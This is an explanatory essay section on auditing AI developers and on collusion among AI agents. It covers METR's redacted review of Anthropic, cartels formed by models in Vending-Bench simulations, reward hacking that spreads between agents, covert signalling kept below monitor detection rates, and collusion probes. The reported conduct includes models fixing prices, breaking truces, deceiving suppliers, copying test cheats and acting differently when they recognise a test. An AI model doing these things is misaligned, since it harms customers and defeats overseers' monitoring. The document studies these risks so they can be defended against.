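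METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, but METR couldn't publish much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help competitors move faster.

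The redactions make the estimate harder to judge. Using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, METR found that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. When it included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Readers who can't see the redacted evidence have little basis for choosing between these explanations.

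The agreement did protect METR's freedom to state its main conclusions and to disclose whether they depended on redacted material. This is a sensible minimum for any confidential audit, because readers at least know when something is missing. METR had weaker terms when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR signed off on the final text (METR, 2026).

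Inside access also let METR compare Anthropic's public claims with its private ones. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version of the same report was less certain, calling it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR used numbers in the private version to calculate a factor of 1.97 from one indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

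OpenAI could not have found this discrepancy by testing Claude from outside, however strong its motive. METR could find it because Anthropic was willing to show its private report to a non-competitor. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic report for not adequately supporting its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak survey. But Anthropic still decides whether to invite METR back, and it supplied most of what METR examined. A company determined to mislead its evaluator could probably do so under this kind of arrangement.

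### Trade secrets, security and competition law

Anthropic's reason for the redactions would apply even more strongly to a competitor's auditor. Information about training methods can save another developer months of work, and an auditor can't forget what it has seen. Sharing a model's weights also increases the risk of theft, because each additional organisation with access is another target, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying its developer.

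Antitrust law also complicates cooperation, because it generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell. Testing each other's released models doesn't restrict sales, but a promise to delay any model that fails a rival's test might. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) describes a suit that chatbot subscribers filed on 18 September. They allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. The suit isn't about mutual testing, but it may make the companies' lawyers more cautious about any joint safety work.

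Three days earlier, OpenAI had been less concerned about antitrust law. 凤凰网's *OpenAI、Anthropic、谷歌Deepmind展开合作，共同研究AI安全措施* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg story, reports that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and didn't think such coordination needed a special exemption. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, compared the coordination to airlines helping each other improve safety.

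### Using a competitor's model as a monitor

An informal proposal from the AI safety community would have competitors check each other continuously. For example, if Anthropic's models wrote the code for its most sensitive research, Anthropic would put that code on a secure server run by a third party. OpenAI would put a monitoring model on the same server, instructed only to flag potentially catastrophic actions. OpenAI's staff wouldn't see the code, and Anthropic's staff wouldn't get the monitoring model's weights. A monitor from another company might notice problems that a second copy of Claude would miss, although different companies' models also miss many of the same problems.

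OpenAI would want proof that Anthropic wasn't using the monitor to speed up its own research. The proposal suggests a zero-knowledge proof, but these were still impractical for large models in 2025. Attested execution is more practical, but it couldn't clearly separate monitoring from helping, because a model that looks for sabotage in code will also find ordinary bugs, and fixing those would help Anthropic's research.

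The server would also hold valuable secrets from both companies, and nobody has yet shown how to make one secure enough for both to accept. Even with such a server, the companies would have to agree on who receives the alarms. If only Anthropic receives them, it can ignore them. If OpenAI receives them too, each alarm reveals something about Anthropic's research, and OpenAI has no authority to stop the work. The third party that runs the server could receive the alarms instead, but it would need permission to inspect the code and the power to halt the research.

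## When do agents with rival owners collude?

Checks between rivals stop working if the rivals cooperate. *Collusion* means that agents coordinate, openly or covertly, against the interests of a principal, a customer or the public. Two suppliers' agents might keep prices high together, or an auditing agent might overlook a fault in exchange for a favour. Agents can also copy each other's misconduct without any agreement, which isn't collusion but can leave a principal just as unprotected.

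### Bribing the auditor

The economist Jean Tirole analysed corrupt supervision in 1986. His model has a principal, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who sometimes finds evidence about the agent that the principal can't see. The supervisor can hide this evidence but can't forge it. If the evidence would cost the agent money, the agent may pay the supervisor to report finding nothing.

Suppose a marketplace hires an outside company's auditing agent to check a supplier's software module. The supplier must refund 30 if the agent reports a serious flaw, and the marketplace pays the company 10 for each verified flaw. The supplier would pay up to 30 for silence, and the company would accept anything above 10, so a bribe of 20 leaves each of them better off by 10. To rule out such bribes, the marketplace must pay more for a verified flaw than the supplier gains from silence, which here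 means more than 30.

With independent checks, a smaller reward is enough to prevent bribes. Suppose the marketplace secretly retests some modules and exposes 20% of the flaws that auditors hide. An exposed supplier pays the refund plus a fine of 40, so the auditor's silence is worth only 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 16 to the supplier. The auditor's owner faces a fine of 20, so it wants an extra 4 to cover the risk, and any reward above 12 prevents the bribe.

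Large rewards also tempt auditors to invent flaws. The supervisor in Tirole's model can't do that, so Tirole's solution works better for signed test records than for opinions about whether a design is safe.

A supplier might also pay an auditor to skip a check. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model. Suppose 5% of modules are flawed, a check costs 0.5, and the supplier doesn't know whether its own module is sound. With a reward of 30, the auditor's owner expects to earn 1.5 from a check, or 1 after costs. The supplier expects the check to cost it 1.5, so both gain if it pays the owner 1.25 to skip the check. Preventing this deal would take a reward above 40, or just above 31 if a check cost only 0.05. Bac and Kucuksenel found that the principal can ignore this kind of collusion when supervision is likely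 to produce information cheaply, which is encouraging for AI auditors.

In a rival audit, the buyer owns the auditing agent, so a payment to the buyer is simply a settlement. The settlement can still harm the buyer's customers, for example if the buyer agrees to keep quiet about a data leak. The agent has no use for money, but it might accept a concession that helps it finish its task, or approve another agent's work in return for approval of its own. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) cites research by Shi and colleagues, who observed agents colluding when they reviewed each other's work, although nobody had asked them to.

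### High prices without an agreement

Sellers can collude without exchanging messages. Suppose two suppliers each earn 10 a day at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 15 that day, but then they compete and each earns 5 a day. Undercutting gains 5 once and loses 5 every day after, so both may keep the price high. Economists call this *tacit collusion*. It is largely legal, partly because people find it hard to sustain without talking.

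Collusion may be easier for software. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues simulated pricing algorithms that learned by trial and error, and the algorithms settled on prices above the competitive level without communicating. The algorithms began by setting prices at random, which few companies would tolerate. In 2024, Fish and colleagues showed that agents based on GPT-4 could also collude tacitly, without first pricing at random. The agents' instructions were only to maximise profit, and they needed a place to keep notes between rounds.

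*Position* (2026), a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, reports similar experiments with DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it acts. In the simulated market, a formula divides customers between sellers by price and lets some customers buy nothing. The agents tended to collude even when instructed not to. The researchers could steer the agents towards extreme collusion or fierce competition, and another language model that read the agents' reasoning couldn't detect the difference.

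If that holds in real markets, a court could obtain a seller's instructions and its agent's complete reasoning and still find no evidence of a conspiracy. A purchasing agent would gain nothing by comparing three quotes, because all three would be high.

Simulated markets are much simpler than real ones, with few sellers and stable conditions. *Position* argues that real markets could make collusion easier, because sellers meet repeatedly and demand is often predictable. But new sellers can also enter real markets and disrupt collusion. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, describe how France's three mobile phone companies avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth company arrived in 2012 and forced them to compete.

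### Cartels among vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has seen models make explicit price agreements. In its Vending-Bench simulation, a model gets $500 and a vending machine and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. In the arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other.

| Arena tests in 2026 | Models | Price agreements |
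|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.6 recruited all three competitors |
| June | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Only Fable 5 proposed any; Opus 4.8 accepted and GPT-5.5 never did |
| July | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Opus 5 proposed or joined one in all six of its games |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None |

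The February result comes from a write-up by Claude World, which reports agreed prices of $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers the June games and adds results from other business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, and a larger share of them were about coordination. In one run it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then considered proposing it as "market stabilization".

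These cartels were often unstable. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of a TechCrunch story, describes one from July. The models were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. After the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi.

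Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. This is a large change from Opus 5 within a few months, so the tendency to form cartels isn't a fixed feature of capable models. But all three September models deceived their suppliers, so a model that refuses to fix prices may still be a dishonest counterparty.

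The simulation may exaggerate the problem. *Andon Labs*, a profile of the company, reports that the instructions in an arena test of Claude Mythos Preview included a threat to shut down underperforming agents, which few employers would write. Fable 5 also sometimes justified misconduct by saying the customers weren't real. There were few games, too, so extreme differences between models are more reliable than smaller ones.

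### Does it matter who made the models?

Rival owners may rent models from the same developer, so it would be worrying if those models cooperated more readily with each other. The vending-machine games don't show whether they do. In June, the model that accepted Fable 5's invitations was also Anthropic's, and the one that refused was OpenAI's. But in February, Opus 4.6 recruited models from Google and OpenAI, so models can cooperate without sharing a developer. In July, the models used human names and didn't know which competitor was which, so they had no simple way to favour a model from their own developer.

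A model might also protect another model from punishment, which would be a serious flaw in an auditor. In the July game, Opus 5 told Sol that it wouldn't report the broken agreement to management because undercutting was competition, not fraud. That view is reasonable and isn't evidence of loyalty between models. A proper test would ask an auditing agent to report a fault that would get the audited agent shut down, and vary whether the two ran on the same model and whether the auditor knew this.

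### Cheating that spreads by example

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on how agents pick up misconduct from each other. The agents worked on programming problems that included a faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. An honest agent could report the faulty test or submit a correct program that failed it.

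| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The first three rows come from OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. A single accepted cheat also raised gpt-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test all 84 times. Vaid cites other researchers who found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a model that behaves well in one setting may not do so in another.

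Cheating seems to spread because the "accepted" label works as permission and the code shows other agents how to cheat. Permission can be enough without an example. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests was accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Rejecting a cheat removes the permission, but other agents can still see the method. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway.

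Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept the overall cheating rate at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. In smaller teams, warnings worked much better before anyone had accepted the cheat. After the same warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% who copied an accepted one.

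The agents in these experiments were teammates, and nobody has shown that an agent copies a rival in the same way. The possibility still matters, because an auditing agent has to read a lot of the supplier's work. If the supplier's code games its own tests and the records show that those tests passed, the auditing agent might treat gaming tests as normal.

Starting each audit with a new agent may reduce cheating. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% among agents that had never seen a cheat.

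### Looking for a hidden signal from outside

When agents coordinate secretly, each message may look innocent. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) gives the example of competing suppliers whose agents bid on a procurement platform. The agents could use the wording or timing of their bids to settle who wins each round. The platform can't inspect the suppliers' models, so it has to look for patterns across many auctions.

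One such pattern is *mutual information*, which measures how much one agent's behaviour reveals about another event:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))].

Suppose supplier A starts half its bids with "Hello" and half with "Good morning", and supplier B bids high half the time. If A's greeting has nothing to do with B's bid, the mutual information between them is zero. If B bids high exactly when A writes "Hello", the mutual information is one bit. If B follows that pattern three times out of four, the mutual information is about 0.19 bits.

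A monitor also needs to know how often such a pattern would appear by chance, which it can estimate by shuffling identities. Suppose four suppliers bid in each of 40 auctions, and the supplier whose bid arrives last wins 25 times. The monitor randomly reassigns the suppliers' names within each auction, recounts the last bidder's wins, and repeats this thousands of times. In the shuffled data, the last bidder wins about 10 times on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7. The real count is about 5.5 standard deviations higher, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

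There could still be an innocent explanation, such as careful suppliers taking longer and calculating better prices. Ghanem therefore proposes setting the alarm threshold using auctions known to be free of collusion, so that no more than 1% or 0.1% of honest cases trigger it. The method would combine several signals, including timing and tool use, because colluders who hide one may reveal themselves through another. The paper sets out how to test this but contains only placeholder results, so nobody yet knows how well the combination works.

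In theory, no test can distinguish colluders' messages from innocent ones if both have exactly the same statistical pattern. Colluders can get closer to matching that pattern by signalling less, and Ghanem argues that below a certain rate of hidden communication, a monitor without inside access does no better than chance.

Suppose an agent normally uses a certain phrase in half its messages. If it raises this to 60% to send a signal, a monitor that knows which phrase to count needs about 100 messages before the shift reaches two standard deviations. If the agent raises it to only 51%, the monitor needs about 10,000. A fainter signal also takes the other colluder more messages to read, which slows the channel. But a slow channel can be enough, because naming one of four suppliers as the next winner takes only two bits. Ghanem warns that current methods largely miss signals that agents spread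 over many sessions.

Tacit price collusion needs no hidden signal, because sellers can simply watch each other's prices. A monitor looking for secret messages would find none.

### Looking inside the model

Developers can try to detect collusion with a *probe*, a small program trained to recognise patterns in a model's internal activity. Mohsin and Rahman found that published probes, which had seemed almost perfect at this, mostly detected whether an agent had been instructed to collude rather than whether it had decided to obey.

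In the earlier tests, every colluder had received such an instruction and no honest agent had. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the instruction and refused. They measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen colluder gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-colluder, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A published probe scored 0.46 at telling colluders from refusers. Their own best probe scored 1.00, but only 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the text the model read.

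Having the monitor score a group discussion after the final vote also inflated the results. At that point, a simple rule that checked for votes for the colluders' choice reached 0.990, but it detected nothing before the vote, when a warning would be useful.

Comparisons with monitors that read only the conversation can also mislead. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the group's secret choice before the vote, so the conversation contained nothing incriminating. The best monitor the researchers could build to read the agents' public positions caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. This is a problem for rivals, who usually have only the conversation.

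Internal activity does carry some information about the decision itself. When the researchers gave agents identical instructions and let them choose whether to collude, a probe trained on those choices scored 0.73 with the instruction removed. It caught 45% of attempts at the same false-alarm rate. Probes scored 0.995 at spotting agents whose collusive goal came from training instead of instructions. But a firm with only black-box access to its supplier's agent can't run any probe on it.

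### Giving colluders a reason to confess

Collusion is hard for outsiders to detect, so competition authorities try to turn the colluders against each other. Under a *leniency* programme, the first company to report a cartel escapes punishment. In 2016, the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for fixing prices. MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion, according to Idowu and colleagues.

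Suppose a cartel is worth 20 to each of two suppliers as long as both stay silent. If only one reports it, that supplier pays nothing and the other pays 100. If both report, each has an even chance of being first and paying nothing. A supplier should then report if it thinks its partner is more than about 29% likely to report. If the authority also pays the first to report 25, reporting is better whatever the partner does.

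The penalties have to fall on the owners, since an AI agent doesn't pay fines. An owner may not know that its agent has joined a cartel, but it can read the agent's logs, which its rivals can't. Leniency for owners who confess gives them a reason to check those logs. This works for explicit agreements but helps less with tacit collusion, where the logs may contain nothing to confess.

Leniency can also reward the agent that started the cartel. In the July vending-machine game, Opus 5 eventually matched Sol's price of $2.14. Sol, which had proposed the agreement and broken it first, then reported Opus 5 to management and demanded a penalty or disqualification. Management never intervened, so the models had little reason to fear a report. A marketplace would have to investigate who started a cartel before granting immunity, and punish the others often enough that agents fear being reported.

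### Rotation, secrecy and market-wide monitoring

Public agencies often rotate staff so that inspectors don't grow too close to the companies they inspect. A marketplace could do the same by assigning a different auditing agent to each job, which would make it harder for an auditor and a supplier to trade favours over time. But replacing one copy of a model with another may change very little, especially if both respond to the same signals. The marketplace should rotate among agents from different companies and clear their memories between audits.

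Colluders can also escape penalties by changing identity. Idowu and colleagues point out that an owner can copy, modify or restart an agent at almost no cost, so a banned "Model A" could soon return as "Model A.1" with a clean record. A marketplace can reduce this problem by tying penalties and reputations to the owner. It is hard to prove whether an agent meant to coordinate or just found a profitable price, so a heavy penalty for every suspicious pattern would punish some honest sellers.

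Changing what sellers can see may work better than punishing them. Sealed bids make it easier for a cartel member to undercut the others without immediate detection. The European Commission took a similar approach when it made container shipping companies stop announcing future price increases that they weren't bound by. Public records used for auditing help buyers check a seller, but they can also help sellers check each other. A marketplace could publish security results while keeping bids and negotiated prices private.

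Someone also has to monitor the whole market for collusion. One firm sees only its own quotes, while the marketplace's operator can compare all suppliers' bids. Idowu and colleagues describe research on public procurement in which software learned to distinguish collusive tenders from competitive ones, and some methods worked even when only a few of the bidders colluded. If suppliers sell through several marketplaces, even an operator may see too little to detect collusion. A regulator that could combine the marketplaces' data would have a better chance.

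### Certifying agents before they trade

*Position* argues that agents should have to pass a behavioural test before they make market decisions, because their reasoning can't be trusted as evidence. The tester would put each agent in simulated markets similar to the one it will work in and measure the prices it sets. Preliminary experiments suggest that developers can steer agents towards competitive prices and that this generalises, so suppliers could fix an agent that fails.

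One objection to certification is that it would hold software to a stricter standard than people, who may lawfully follow a competitor's price. *Position* replies that the law tolerates this because tacit collusion between people is difficult and unstable, which may not be true of AI agents. That reply is persuasive if the laboratory results carry over to real markets, but compulsory testing of every pricing agent would be expensive if they don't. Certification could sensibly start in markets with few sellers and frequent price changes, where collusion is easiest.

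A certificate would also need to cover how an agent behaves around other agents. Opus 4.8 never proposed a cartel in the June arena games but joined when Fable 5 invited it, and most of the models in Vaid's experiments cheated far more once they had seen a successful cheat. Tests should therefore include agents that propose price agreements and agents that break rules successfully. Fable 5's remarks about simulated customers suggest that some agents will behave differently if they recognise the test, so regulators would still need to watch prices after certification. Any change to the model or its instructions should require a new test.

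Auditing agents need their own test for collusion. A marketplace could give an agent a module with a known flaw and have a fake supplier offer a favour, such as a faster sign-off or a favourable review, for a clean report. In a second run, the supplier could make the same offer before the audit begins, to see whether the agent skips the check.
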